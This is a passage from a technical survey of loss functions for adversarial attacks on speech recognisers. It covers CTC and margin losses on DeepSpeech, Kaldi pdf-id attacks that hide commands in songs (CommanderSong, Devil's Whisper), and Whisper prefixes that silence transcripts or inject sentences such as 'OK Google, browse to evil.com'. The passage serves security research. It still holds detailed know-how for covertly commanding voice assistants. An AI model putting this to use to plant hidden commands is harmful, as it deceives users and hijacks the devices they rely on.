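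The second step lowered the mean distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB on the same 100 Common Voice clips. If the speech peaks at 10,000, the perturbation's peak falls from about 282 to 126, a factor of 2.2. In their earlier work on images, the choice of loss changed the distortion by a factor of 3 or more.

These numbers don't show whether a listener would notice the changes. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* claims that anyone would recognise the CTC version as altered. Carlini and Wagner had compared −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

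The quieter examples are guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding. A margin loss of zero means that π is the most likely single alignment, but beam search may still output a different text. In the two-frame example from the first section, the margin loss for an empty transcript is zero, yet beam search outputs "a". Carlini and Wagner found that on DeepSpeech, beam search often gave a text closer to the target than to the original but not an exact match, which is a failure by their criterion.

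A public copy of the Carlini and Wagner code supports only the CTC loss, so anyone who reruns the attack from it may get only the first step. The copy includes a warning that it is not the version used in the paper. Each time the attack succeeds, the code lowers the cap on peak level to 80% of its current value, a drop of about 1.9 dB.

### Dense text, music and silence

Three special cases show how much the distortion depends on the task. The last column gives the perturbation's peak as a share of the original audio's peak, converted from decibels.

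| Task on DeepSpeech | Distortion | Relative peak |
|---|---|---|
| New sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB (mean) | 2.8% |
| New sentence, margin loss | −38 dB (mean) | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB (mean) | 12.6% |
| Speech hidden in music | −20 dB (mean) | 10% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | below 0.6% |

At 50 characters per second, the limit for DeepSpeech, the target fills every frame. The only possible alignment is the text itself, so the attacker can use the margin loss from the start and skip the CTC step. The optimisation is simpler, but the task is much harder because no frame can hold a blank or repeat the previous frame's character. The mean distortion is −18 dB, ten times the amplitude of the distortion from an ordinary margin-loss attack.

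One example on the Carlini and Wagner demonstration page alters four seconds of a Bach cello suite so that DeepSpeech transcribes it as "speech can be embedded in music". DeepSpeech outputs no text for the original clip.

For silence, Carlini and Wagner use a margin loss that accepts either a blank or a space in each frame:

max(highest score of any letter − higher score of blank and space, 0),

again with the printed terms reversed. In a frame where "e" has 0.5, the blank 0.2 and the space 0.1, the loss is 0.3. In a frame where the blank or the space already leads, it is zero from the start.

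Silence is an easier target than a sentence because the attacker only has to weaken whichever letter scores highest in each frame, without creating particular sounds at particular times. The margin loss ties a target sentence to one alignment, but any combination of blanks and spaces counts as silence, so a clip of 250 frames has 2²⁵⁰ acceptable alignments.

### Houdini: a loss built on the error rate

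An earlier loss also drops to zero when the recogniser outputs the target, but it scores whole texts and needs no fixed alignment. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, objected that nobody had shown that making the CTC loss worse reliably makes the word error rate (WER) worse. The WER itself changes only in jumps, so they multiplied it by a smooth factor:

Houdini loss = Pr(g(y) − g(ŷ) < γ) · error(ŷ, y).

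Here ŷ is the text the recogniser outputs, y is a reference text, g is the recogniser's score for a text, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. For a CTC model, the score sums over all alignments of the text.

Suppose the output has a WER of 50% against the reference. If the reference scores 1 below the output, the probability is 0.84 and the loss is 0.42. If it scores 3 below, the probability is 0.999 and the loss is almost 0.5. The loss never exceeds the WER, and approaches it as the output's score rises further above the reference's.

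In an untargeted attack, y is the true transcript and the attacker raises the loss. Houdini worked better than the CTC loss for this when Cisse and colleagues tested both on 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings. Their recogniser was similar to DeepSpeech 2 and had a WER of 12% without an attack. Under the tightest of four max-norm limits, attacks with the CTC loss raised the WER to 20%, and attacks with Houdini raised it to 46.5%. Under the loosest limit, the figures were 68% and 96.1%.

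In a targeted attack, y is the attacker's text and the attacker lowers the loss, which is zero when the output matches the target because the error is then zero. These attacks worked poorly. When the target sounded very different from the speech, the recogniser made mistakes, but they did not necessarily bring its output closer to the target. The output came closer when the target sounded similar to the speech. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the output was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". Its WER against the target is 60%, so even this attack fails an exact-match test.

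The size of the gradient may explain this, although Cisse and colleagues did not test that explanation. It is proportional to e^(−gap²/2), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. This factor is 0.61 for a gap of 1, 0.011 for a gap of 3, and about 2 × 10⁻²² for a gap of 10. If the scores are log-probabilities, a target that sounds nothing like the recording can easily score more than 10 lower, which leaves the attack with almost no gradient to follow.

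If the scores are plain probabilities, the gap cannot exceed 1, but the gradient for an unlikely target is close to zero, because a probability's gradient is proportional to the probability itself. The attack would mainly lower the probability of the current output without raising that of the target, which fits the observed transcripts that were wrong but unrelated to the target. The CTC loss avoids both problems by taking the logarithm of the target's probability, which divides the gradient by that probability and keeps it large when the target is unlikely.

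Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech than on images. Six months later, Carlini and Wagner used the plain CTC loss to make a recogniser output arbitrary sentences. They attacked a different recogniser and allowed thousands of steps, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the difficulty came from the earlier attack rather than from speech itself.

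### Extra weight on the last wrong letters

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, returned to the "ABCX" problem on DeepSpeech, but kept the CTC loss. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn the transcript into the target, and timed how long the attack took to reduce that number. Going from three edits to two took 7.5% of the running time, from two to one 15.4%, and from one to none 32.2%, so the last three edits took more than half the total.

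Their attack compares the current transcript with the target, finds the frames behind the wrong characters, and traces these back to intervals of the waveform. It then minimises

CTC loss(x + α · δ, t) + c · distortion,

where α is 1.2 for samples in those intervals and 1 everywhere else. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, every sample of δ moves by the same amount per step, and the weight makes the audio in the key intervals move 20% further. After the first success, the attack multiplies its step size by 0.8 every 50 iterations so as not to overshoot quieter solutions. The CTC loss still rewards extra strength in letters that are already right, so this method redirects the effort without ever switching it off.

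The attack also alters only 75% of the samples. Its distortion term is the mean square of δ plus the total variation of x + δ, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring samples. (The printed formula has a stray minus sign in front of one δ.) The total variation term discourages harsh, jagged noise. On a flat stretch of audio, for example, perturbations of (5, 5, 5) and (5, −5, 5) have the same mean square, but the first adds no variation and the second adds 20.

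With a beam-search decoder and at most 500 iterations, Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on all 100 clips. It took 251 seconds on average, with a mean distortion of −46.9 dB (printed without the minus sign) and an SNR of 31.9 dB. They compare this with the −38 dB and roughly one hour that Carlini and Wagner reported in 2018. Part of the difference in speed comes from how the time was counted, since Carlini and Wagner had already cut it to a few minutes per example by processing ten together.

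It is hard to tell which changes produced the 9 dB advantage in distortion. When Liu and colleagues replaced the total-variation term with the plain L2 norm and kept everything else, they still reached −44.9 dB. The new term accounts for about 2 dB, and the rest could come from the weighting, the sampling, the shrinking steps or differences in set-up. Liu and colleagues also say that Carlini and Wagner needed the preliminary CTC solution because finding the best weight for each character takes too much computation. The reason Carlini and Wagner gave in 2018 was the computation needed to search through alignments.

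Perturbing fewer audio samples made the adversarial examples more robust to added noise. Liu and colleagues added random noise of up to ±5 to each sample, on the 16-bit scale, and counted how many examples still gave the target text. This was true of 23% of the examples made with the 2018 attack, compared with 42% when the new attack changed 75% of the samples and 71% when it changed 5%. With noise of up to ±30, the shares were 1%, 6% and 27%. But restricting the attack to very few samples lowered both the SNR and the success rate.

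## Losses on sound states in hybrid recognisers: pdf-id matching and cross-entropy

The network in a hybrid recogniser scores sound states, not letters, so the attacker has to convert the target sentence into states before computing any loss. Yuan, Chen and colleagues did this in *CommanderSong* (2018) to hide spoken commands in songs, and Schönherr and colleagues did it the same year to hide sentences in speech, music and birdsong. Both groups attacked Kaldi models, but they chose the states differently and used different losses.

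### From "Echo" to pdf-ids

A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that makes up a word. "Echo" has three, which Kaldi writes as eh, k and ow. A phoneme changes while a person is speaking it, so a hidden Markov model divides it into states and lists the permitted moves between them. Kaldi gives each of these moves a number, the transition-id. It also assigns each state a pdf-id, the number of the column in the network's output that scores it. Yuan and colleagues worked through Kaldi's source code to find out how these numbers fit together in the ASpIRE chain model, a public English recogniser:

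| Sound in "Echo" | State | Pdf-id | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| eh | 0 | 6383 | on to state 1, or out |
| eh | 1 | 5760 | stay, or out |
| k | 0 | 6673 | on to state 1, or out |
| k | 1 | 3787 | stay, or out |
| ow | 0 | 5316 | on to state 1, or out |
| ow | 1 | 8335 | stay, or out |

(Their text gives each phoneme three states. The table has only two that score any audio, and the third seems to be the exit.)

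Suppose the opening vowel lasts eight frames. It spends the first frame in state 0 and leaves by transition 15985. It then spends seven frames in state 1, taking transition 16189 six times and leaving by 16190 in the eighth frame. The first transition belongs to pdf-id 6383 and those in the other seven frames belong to 5760, so the vowel's pdf-id sequence is 6383 followed by 5760 seven times, as Yuan and colleagues give it. They reasoned that if the network's output for a piece of music shows the same sequence, Kaldi should decode that music as eh.

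### Pdf-id sequence matching

Their attack starts from a clean recording of the command, usually from a text-to-speech program:

1. Run the command through the network and note the likeliest pdf-id in each frame. This gives the target sequence b.
2. Do the same for the song, which gives a second sequence, g(x).
3. Alter the song until its sequence equals b or comes close to it.

The printed objective is

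minimise ‖g(x + δ) − b‖₁ subject to |δ(t)| ≤ l for every sample t,

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sequences, and l caps the change to any sample.

The distance is zero exactly when the two sequences agree, so we can use it to test whether the attack has finished, but gradient descent cannot minimise it.

One fault is that pdf-ids are labels, so the difference between two of them has no acoustic meaning. The first and second halves of the vowel eh have pdf-ids 6383 and 5760, which are 623 apart. The start of the consonant k has pdf-id 6673, which is 290 from the first half of eh. The printed formula therefore gives a frame that should sound like the start of eh a smaller loss if it sounds like the start of k than if it sounds like the rest of the same vowel. Renumbering the columns would change these distances without changing how the recogniser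 behaves.

The other fault is that g picks the most likely pdf-id, and that choice changes only in jumps. Suppose the target state has probability 0.30 in some frame and another state has 0.50. An attack that moves them to 0.39 and 0.41 has made progress, but the other state is still more likely, so the printed distance stays the same. Its gradient is zero until the two probabilities cross. The finished transcript, one stage later in the recogniser, is useless for gradient descent for the same reason. The negative logarithm of the target's probability, by contrast, falls from 1.20 to 0.94.

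A perfect match also doesn't guarantee the right words, because the decoder uses all the scores in each frame, not only the highest. As with CTC, the language model can outweigh a narrow lead. Conversely, an imperfect match can still produce the right words, because the word graph can correct a few wrong frames. This is presumably why Yuan and colleagues accepted a sequence close to b.

### What the attack probably minimised

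Yuan and colleagues report that they optimised their objective by gradient descent, so their program almost certainly used a smooth quantity that the formula leaves out. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), by an overlapping team, builds on the same method and describes the optimisation again. It follows the gradient of a loss J(x, y), where y is "the probability value of the target pdf-id sequence". This suggests that the loss uses the probabilities of the target states rather than differences between pdf-id numbers. A cross-entropy would fit that description, but so would a squared or absolute difference between probabilities.

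The equation around J doesn't settle what the loss is. It uses the loss where the method needs its gradient, and it adds the resulting step to the audio, although minimising a loss means subtracting it. *Disappeared Command* (Xu, Zhu and Yang, 2022) reused pdf-id matching on a Mandarin Kaldi model, but it too gives only a general "network loss" and follows the sign of its gradient. The exact function behind CommanderSong's results therefore remains unclear. Chen and colleagues released code, last updated in July 2020 according to Ecosyste.ms' *Devil-Whisper-Attack*, and for anyone reproducing the attack it is a better source for the loss than the printed formula.

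### Cross-entropy on the states

Schönherr and colleagues named a standard loss, the cross-entropy between the network's output and a target state for each frame. If s_i is the target state in frame i and y_i(k) is the network's output for state k, the loss is

cross-entropy = −Σ_i log y_i(s_i).

If the target state has probability 0.2 in a frame and two other states have 0.7 and 0.1, the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61. Raising the target state's probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.51.

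Their paper prints the formula with output and target swapped, as −Σ output · log(target). With a target of 1 for the wanted state and 0 for the rest, the example frame would contribute 0.7 times the logarithm of zero, so the loss would be infinite until the network gave every other state zero probability.

Replacing the zeros with small numbers makes the swapped version finite, but its gradient is still small when the wanted state has a low probability, which is when the attack most needs a large one. Suppose the targets are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the wanted state has a probability of 0.001. The slope with respect to that state's raw score is then about −0.005, against −0.999 for the standard form. With so small a gradient, an attack would struggle to add a sound that the recording doesn't already contain. Schönherr and colleagues' attack did this easily, so the swap is very likely a mistake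 in the write-up.

The state-level cross-entropy is the CTC loss restricted to a single alignment, so it also rewards raising the target state's probability in frames that are already correct. Because the alignment is fixed, the attack cannot shift probability between alignments as it can with the CTC loss, and the attacker has to get the timing right at the start.

### Why the choice of alignment matters

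Many sequences of states lead to the same text, partly because a sentence can pass through its states quickly or slowly. Yuan and colleagues took their timing from a separate recording of a synthetic voice. If that voice holds a vowel for eight frames, the song has to be altered to resemble the vowel for eight frames, whether or not the music there suits it.

Yuan and colleagues eased this by deleting repeated frames from b. They say people need at least six frames to make out a phoneme, while most recognisers need only three or four. The vowel in "Echo" could shrink from eight frames to four (pdf-id 6383 once, then 5760 three times), which would halve the number of frames the attack has to alter. They do not report how much distortion this saved. Deleting frames also addresses only half of the problem, since a shorter vowel may still fall in the wrong place.

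Schönherr and colleagues used forced alignment, which fits the states of the target text to the recording that the attacker is going to alter. Kaldi includes the algorithm, because training a hybrid recogniser requires the same step with true transcripts. Suppose the target has two states, s₁ and then s₂, the clip has four frames, and the network gives these probabilities for the unaltered audio (other states share the rest):

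| | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Frame 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Frame 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Three alignments keep the states in order and use both:

| Alignment | Probability | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ s₂ s₂ s₂ | 0.0096 | 4.65 |
| s₁ s₁ s₂ s₂ | 0.0032 | 5.74 |
| s₁ s₁ s₁ s₂ | 0.0008 | 7.13 |

Forced alignment picks the first. Dividing the clip equally between the states would give the second, and the attacker would then have to turn frame 2 into s₁ even though it already resembles s₂. When a text didn't fit the recording at all, Schönherr and colleagues divided the clip equally instead.

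In their experiments, forced alignment helped when audible noise was limited. With no limit, 500 steps of descent and equal division gave a word error rate (WER) of 1.43% against the target, averaged over 70 utterances, which left almost nothing for a better alignment to improve. When the perturbation was held near the limits of hearing, with a tolerance of 20 dB, the WER under equal division rose to 64.29%. Forced alignment lowered it to 36.43% and reduced the average excess over the hearing limits from 7.04 to 5.49 dB. An attacker who can add as much noise as necessary can impose the target sounds even where they fit the recording badly, whereas one under a tight limit needs to place them where they fit better.

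The number of target phonemes per second of audio matters for the same reason. Schönherr and colleagues made 200 examples at each of several densities. The WER was lowest at about four phonemes per second and clearly higher at greater densities.

Forced alignment runs only once, on the original audio, so the attack cannot switch to a different timing if one becomes easier to produce as the perturbation grows. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss also keeps the alignment fixed, but takes it from audio that is already transcribed as the target text.

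### What CommanderSong achieved on files

Yuan and colleagues chose 12 commands, such as "Echo open the front door" and "Okay google read mail", and 26 songs from pop, rock, rap and soft music. They fed the altered songs to Kaldi as files and reported a 100% success rate for every command.

| Measure | Result over the 12 commands |
|---|---|
| Success rate, counted in words | 100% for each |
| Average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) | 14 to 18.6 dB |
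| Length of the command | 193 to 387 frames |
| Time to make one example | 1.0 to 1.9 hours |

The 100% success rate is the number of command words that Kaldi decoded correctly divided by the number of words in the command, so extra words in the transcript don't lower it. Carlini and Wagner's requirement of an exact match is stricter. Pairing every command with every song would also make 312 files, but the paper mentions only "more than 200" and doesn't explain the difference. If the missing combinations were failed attempts, the true success rate would be lower.

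Yuan and colleagues thought the perturbation too slight to notice, because an SNR of 14 dB puts it below 4% of the song. That is a share of the power. In amplitude, 14 dB corresponds to 20%. (They also ran a listening survey, which is better evidence on this point than either percentage.)

The times come from a server with one graphics card. Commands with words such as "GPS" and "airplane" took longer, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to those words being rare in the model's training data. Schönherr and colleagues needed under two minutes for a ten-second file on an ordinary six-core processor. The two groups attacked different Kaldi models, so the difference in speed cannot be attributed to the loss.

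The two attacks distorted the audio about equally until Schönherr and colleagues added hearing limits. Without those limits, their successful examples had an average SNR of 15.88 dB. They compare this with 15.32 dB for CommanderSong, but a plain average of CommanderSong's 12 published values is 15.85 dB. These numbers show no sign that one state-level loss produces quieter perturbations than the other, though the recordings and targets also differed.

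The music supplies part of the command, and the perturbation adds the rest. When Yuan and colleagues used a silent clip as the carrier in the loudspeaker version of their attack, the attack still worked, but the result sounded much like the spoken command. They then subtracted an original song from its altered version, and the recogniser could not recognise the command from the remaining perturbation.

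Adding noise at an SNR of 15 dB defeated almost all the examples of "open the door" that were fed to Kaldi as audio files. Reducing the sampling rate to 70% of the original defeated all of them, while Kaldi still recognised 91% of the genuine commands. Yuan and colleagues optimised other examples for playing through loudspeakers, with random noise added at every step. These resisted the added noise, but only 8% still worked after the resampling.

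None of the CommanderSong examples that Yuan and colleagues tried on DeepSpeech worked. Kaldi and DeepSpeech use different networks and output symbols, so the pdf-id loss did nothing to push the audio towards DeepSpeech's letters. But when the researchers ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 10 finished examples until DeepSpeech also transcribed the command, Kaldi still recognised it. One file can therefore carry the same command for both designs if the attacker optimises for both.

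### Devil's Whisper: a hybrid as a stand-in

By 2020 Chen and colleagues were using the ASpIRE model mainly to attack commercial recognisers whose networks they could not see. Plain CommanderSong examples transferred badly, and Google's speech service recognised only fragments such as "Hey Google". In a later test they played CommanderSong examples of eight commands to Google, Microsoft and Amazon assistants ten times each, and every attempt failed.

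The failures on Amazon's Echo are worth noting, because Schönherr and colleagues had partly reverse-engineered its firmware and found signs that it runs Kaldi. Two recognisers built with one toolkit still have different networks and different pdf-ids. (The loudspeaker may have contributed to the failures as well.)

One of the two changes Chen and colleagues made was to add momentum, so that each step follows a running total of past gradients and not just the latest one. If a sample's gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and the sample hardly moves. If the gradient is +1 every time, the total goes 1, 2, 3 and the sample moves faster with each step. The steps therefore follow persistent directions, which had helped image attacks to transfer.

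The larger change was to add a second model. For each commercial service, they synthesised recordings of the chosen commands, altered their speed and noise, and kept those that the service transcribed correctly and with confidence. About 1,500 queries provided enough audio to train a small Kaldi model to imitate the service on those commands. The attack then optimised the song against the large ASpIRE model, passed the result to the small one, and went back to the large one if no example had worked.

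In one run, Amazon's service transcribed the audio as "I don't" after the steps on the large model. The transcript changed to "notification" after 10 to 30 steps on the small model, and to the full command, "clear notification", after 48 to 60.

Queries cost money and may look suspicious, so the attack sends only some of its examples to the service. It queries more often as the transcript improves. If the normal interval is T steps and the last transcript contained s words of the command, the next query comes after T/(s + 1) steps, rounded down. With T = 30 and s = 2, the next query comes after 10 steps.

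An attacker can find pdf-ids only for words in the hybrid recogniser's pronunciation dictionary, a restriction that attacks on letters do not have. Neither Kaldi model had an entry for "YouTube", "WiFi" or "Cortana", so Chen and colleagues used the pdf-ids of similar-sounding phrases, such as "you too boo" and "why fi".

The table shows how many of the 10 commands for each service had at least one example that worked when sent as a file in October 2019.

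| Service | ASpIRE model with momentum | Alternating with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Google, phone-call model | 10 | 10 |
| Google, command model | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft Bing | 2 | 10 |
| IBM | 3 | 10 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 1 | 4 |

The counts favour the attack because a command counts as successful if one example works, however many others failed. For examples played through a loudspeaker, the share of successful commands rose from 26% to 98%, but an example had to work only twice in up to 30 attempts. The examples in the file tests had an average SNR between 9.4 and 13.4 dB, which made them noisier than CommanderSong's file-fed examples.

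Both the large model and the small local one seem to have been necessary. With the full method, Chen and colleagues got all four commands to work on Google's command model. Only one worked when they used the local model alone, trained on 5,100 queries, and only one worked when they kept the large model but trained the local one without any audio checked by Google.

Xu and colleagues extended the silent-carrier approach by optimising a perturbation with no music under it until their Mandarin model recognised the command, and only then searching for music to cover it. On three Chinese commercial services, an average of 81.57% of the characters matched before they added the music and 69.27% after. The examples transferred because they kept so much of the sound of the real command, which makes this attack on sound states close to speech synthesis. For the same reason, a listener could often make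 out the command when no music covered it.

### Hybrid recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Recent attack research has mostly moved to end-to-end recognisers, in which a single network converts audio to characters or tokens. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) tested its examples on open end-to-end models such as QuartzNet, Citrinet and several Conformers. *GhostPrefix*, Pizarro and colleagues, and Nafez and colleagues also worked on end-to-end models in 2026. This fits Srivastav and colleagues' tally of open recognisers, which includes no hybrids.

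That is evidence about published models and the papers that attack them. It is much weaker evidence about products, because a company can run an older recogniser for years without announcing it. A hybrid still in service would have the weaknesses that Yuan and colleagues and Schönherr and colleagues found in 2018 unless someone had added a defence, but their success rates come from two particular Kaldi models and may not carry over.

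## Cross-entropy over output tokens in attention and transducer models

An attack that targets acoustic states must first assign a state to each frame. Attention models don't tie tokens to particular frames, so the attacker only has to supply the target text, split into the model's tokens.

### From earlier tokens to the next one

*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's Whisper produces a transcript. The encoder turns the whole recording into a sequence of vectors. The decoder starts from a few special tokens that mark the start of a transcript, the language, and the task (transcribing or translating). It uses these tokens and the encoder's output to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Greedy decoding adds the most likely token to the sequence and runs the decoder again. It stops when the most likely token is the special token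 that marks the end of the text.

Write t₁, t₂, …, t_L for the tokens of the target, the last of which is the end-of-text token. The attack loss is

token cross-entropy = −Σ_j log p(t_j | x + δ, t₁, …, t_(j−1)).

This sum is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole token sequence. The CTC loss is also the negative logarithm of the target's probability, but computing it requires adding up the probabilities of every alignment that reduces to the target text. An attention model has no alignments to add up, so its loss is computed along the single sequence of target tokens. Unlike the cross-entropy on sound states, this loss doesn't specify when each word must occur, so the optimiser can put the evidence for a word anywhere in the recording where the decoder will pick it up.

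### Correct history in the loss, the model's own output in use

Suppose the speaker says "start the car" and the target is "stop now". After some steps of descent, the model gives these probabilities:

| Step | Earlier tokens supplied | Target token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | stop | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 2 | stop | now | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 3 | stop, now | end of text | 0.9 | 0.11 |

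The loss is 1.13. Each row is calculated as if the earlier target tokens were already in place, a practice called teacher forcing. Teacher forcing gives the attacker a smooth loss, whereas a decoder running freely would pick a token at each step, and that choice changes only in jumps.

When deployed, the model predicts each token from its own earlier outputs, not from the target tokens. If "start" has a probability of 0.5 in the first step, greedy decoding outputs "start" and continues from it. The two values of 0.9 no longer apply, because they are probabilities of what follows "stop". After "start", the most likely continuation may well be "the car". The transcript is then the original sentence, with a word error rate (WER) of 150% against the target, although two of the three terms in the loss were close to their minimum.

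A different perturbation might give every target token a probability of 0.6. Its loss is higher, at 1.53, but greedy decoding outputs "stop now" because no other token can have a probability above 0.4 at any step. Any loss below 0.69 guarantees that greedy decoding outputs the target. At such a loss, the target sequence has a probability above one half, and because this is the product of the probabilities at each step, each of those must also exceed one half. CTC has no such threshold for greedy decoding.

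Beam search can sometimes repair an early error because it keeps both "start" and "stop" and compares the finished texts. In the table, "stop now" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. If the continuation of "start" is less certain and "start the car" has a probability of 0.29, beam search outputs the target, "stop now".

### Full sentences on Lingvo

Qin and colleagues minimised token cross-entropy on Lingvo for 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech's clean test set. For each recording, they chose a target of roughly the same length from the transcripts of other recordings in the set, because they considered it unrealistic to make a 10-word clip produce 20 words. In all 1,000 attacks, Lingvo's transcription matched the target exactly.

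Qin and colleagues first used the cross-entropy alone under a shrinking max-norm limit, then added a penalty on sound above the masking threshold. Lingvo transcribed the attacker's sentences far more accurately than real speech, because the attacker keeps adjusting the audio until the output matches. The examples worked in simulated rooms only if they had been optimised for echoes.

### Whisper, one recording at a time

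Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tried the same kind of attack on Whisper and found that the usual version struggled. The first token was particularly hard to move. They gave it twice the weight of the others:

loss = (2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_L) / (L + 1),

where ℓ_j is the cross-entropy of token j. In the "stop now" example, the first token's share of the loss rises from 81% to 90%. Olivier and Raj don't explain why the first token resists. A likely reason is that every later token gets help from the correct target tokens before it, while the first has only the audio and the special tokens.

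Every targeted attack aimed at the sentence "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and ran for up to 2,000 steps. The max-norm limit started at 0.1, with samples scaled between −1 and 1, and the attack multiplied the limit by 0.7 after each success, up to eight times. The untargeted attacks raised the cross-entropy of the true transcript for 200 steps on 75 LibriSpeech clips. The table gives the results with Whisper's default beam search, which keeps five candidates. Models marked "en" handle only English.

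| Whisper model | WER, white noise at 0 dB SNR | WER, untargeted attack at 35 dB SNR | Targeted successes | Average SNR, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 89.6% | 99.0% | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB |
| base.en | 64.7% | 92.8% | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB |
| small.en | 46.1% | 67.2% | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB |
| medium.en | 40.3% | 52.9% | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB |
| tiny | 93.2% | 103% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| base | 77.9% | 90.3% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
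| small | 52.0% | 75.4% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 36.5% | 49.5% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| large | 32.6% | 45.3% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

White noise at 0 dB has the same power as the speech. The untargeted perturbation had about 3,000 times less power but degraded every model more. Whisper's well-known tolerance of ordinary noise therefore gives little protection against optimised noise.

The targeted results rest on only 17 clips, so a single clip changes the success rate by almost 6 percentage points. Still, the attack succeeded in 60 of 68 attempts on the English-only models and 47 of 68 on the multilingual models of the same sizes, which suggests that the multilingual ones are harder to control. Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only above 30 dB SNR, yet the averages in the last two rows are lower, perhaps because they include failed attempts.

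Because each token depends on those before it, an attacker can also degrade the transcript by changing just one of the special tokens at the start. Multilingual Whisper models detect the language before they transcribe. Olivier and Raj applied cross-entropy to language detection alone and made the medium model detect the wrong language, using 30 steps and a perturbation at 45 dB SNR. The WER rose above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, and by 16 to 60 points on English and Italian. A single perturbation for all recordings, at 40 dB SNR and built from 70 training sentences, still added 20 to 40 points in every language.

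### The end-of-text token

Since then, as *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes, attacks on Whisper have moved from perturbations for one recording towards universal prefixes, short clips that the attacker plays before any speech. The simplest target is an empty transcript. Raina and colleagues cut the cross-entropy down to its first term and made the end-of-text token the target:

loss = −Σ_n log p(first token = end of text | prefix followed by recording n).

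The sum runs over the training recordings. If the attack succeeds, decoding stops before the model has transcribed a single word.

The prefix lasts 0.64 seconds, so the attacker has 10,240 samples to choose. Raina and colleagues capped the amplitude of each sample at 0.02, or about 655 on the 16-bit scale. They optimised a separate prefix for each of eight Whisper models on 2,864 LibriSpeech recordings and tested it on 2,939 others. The prefixes produced empty transcripts for between 97.8% and 99.7% of the test recordings, which normally gave about 18 words each. Random audio of the same length produced no empty transcripts. Building a prefix took between half an hour and 8.4 hours on one data-centre graphics card.

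The attack failed mostly on long recordings. On the tiny model, the clips where it failed normally produced 75 words on average, and the attack still cut them to 11, almost entirely by deleting words. Raina and colleagues also measured how strongly the first token depended on each part of the audio. The gradient was 835 for the prefix and 4.8 for the speech in successful attacks on the tiny model, compared with 101 and 192 in failed ones.

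The prefixes also worked on other kinds of recording, including TED talks and BBC broadcasts, with a lowest success rate of 92.4%. When Raina and colleagues switched Whisper from transcribing to translating, the tiny model's prefix still silenced at least 94% of recordings in four languages, but the medium model's prefix worked on only 10.5% of the French recordings and 50.7% of the German ones. A token early in the decoder's sequence sets the task, and the attacker had optimised the prefix for transcription.

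*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that, for the smaller models, an attacker can make the prefix less audible than it is with these settings and keep most of its effect.

### Prefixes that dictate a sentence

An attacker can also make the decoder output a chosen sentence before it stops. In its targeted mode, *GhostPrefix* minimises the cross-entropy of a full target sentence, averaged over many recordings, and gives the first token extra weight when the model is Whisper. If the decoder outputs the sentence and then the end-of-text token, it never transcribes the real speech.

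The target was again "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and only an exact match counted. The attack needed more sound than silencing did, with prefixes of 1.75 to 3 seconds and a max-norm limit of 0.05. On the LibriSpeech test set, the success rate ranged from 83.9% on Whisper large-v3 to 99.6% on the small version. The two Omnilingual ASR models with token decoders were in between, at about 92%. (The abstract gives an average of 93.4%, but the eight published rates average 94.4%.)

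In a second mode, the target is a false phrase followed by the model's own transcript of the clean audio, so it differs for every recording. With the phrase "Give me a wrong answer", the prefix succeeded on 92% to nearly 100% of recordings for all the models with token decoders. The rest of the transcript had a WER of about 2% on the Omnilingual models, which fits *GhostPrefix*'s description of it as largely undisturbed, but the WER on Whisper was 10% to 21%.

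The prefixes also worked over the air after the attackers optimised them with simulated echoes, filtering and noise. The average success rate was 91.5% for added phrases and 89.5% for full targets. In the indoor tests, however, the loudspeaker was 20 cm from the victim's laptop for added phrases and 10 cm for full targets, and the full targets were as short as "You're fired".

### Where raising the token loss fails

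For an untargeted prefix, the obvious method is to raise the cross-entropy of the correct transcript, as Olivier and Raj did for single recordings. *GhostPrefix* compares this with a loss that ignores the text. If h is the encoder, the second method maximises

the mean squared difference between h(prefix followed by x) and h(x),

so that the decoder receives vectors unlike those from the clean recording.

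| Model | WER, token loss | WER, encoder loss |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual ASR, 300M | 44% | 181% |
| Whisper base | 99.6% | 100.1% |
| Whisper medium | 98.9% | 102.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.4% | 103.4% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 7.5% | 101.3% |

*GhostPrefix* attributes the weakness of the token loss to its reference, the correct transcript, which differs for every recording. The gradients from different recordings therefore have little in common, but a single half-second prefix has to work on all of them. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the token loss worked so well on the base and medium models.

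An empty transcript has a WER of exactly 100%, because every word counts as a deletion. The encoder loss's averages near 100% on Whisper could therefore mean that the prefix mostly silences the model. Its 181% on the Omnilingual model must include many inserted words.

### The transducer loss

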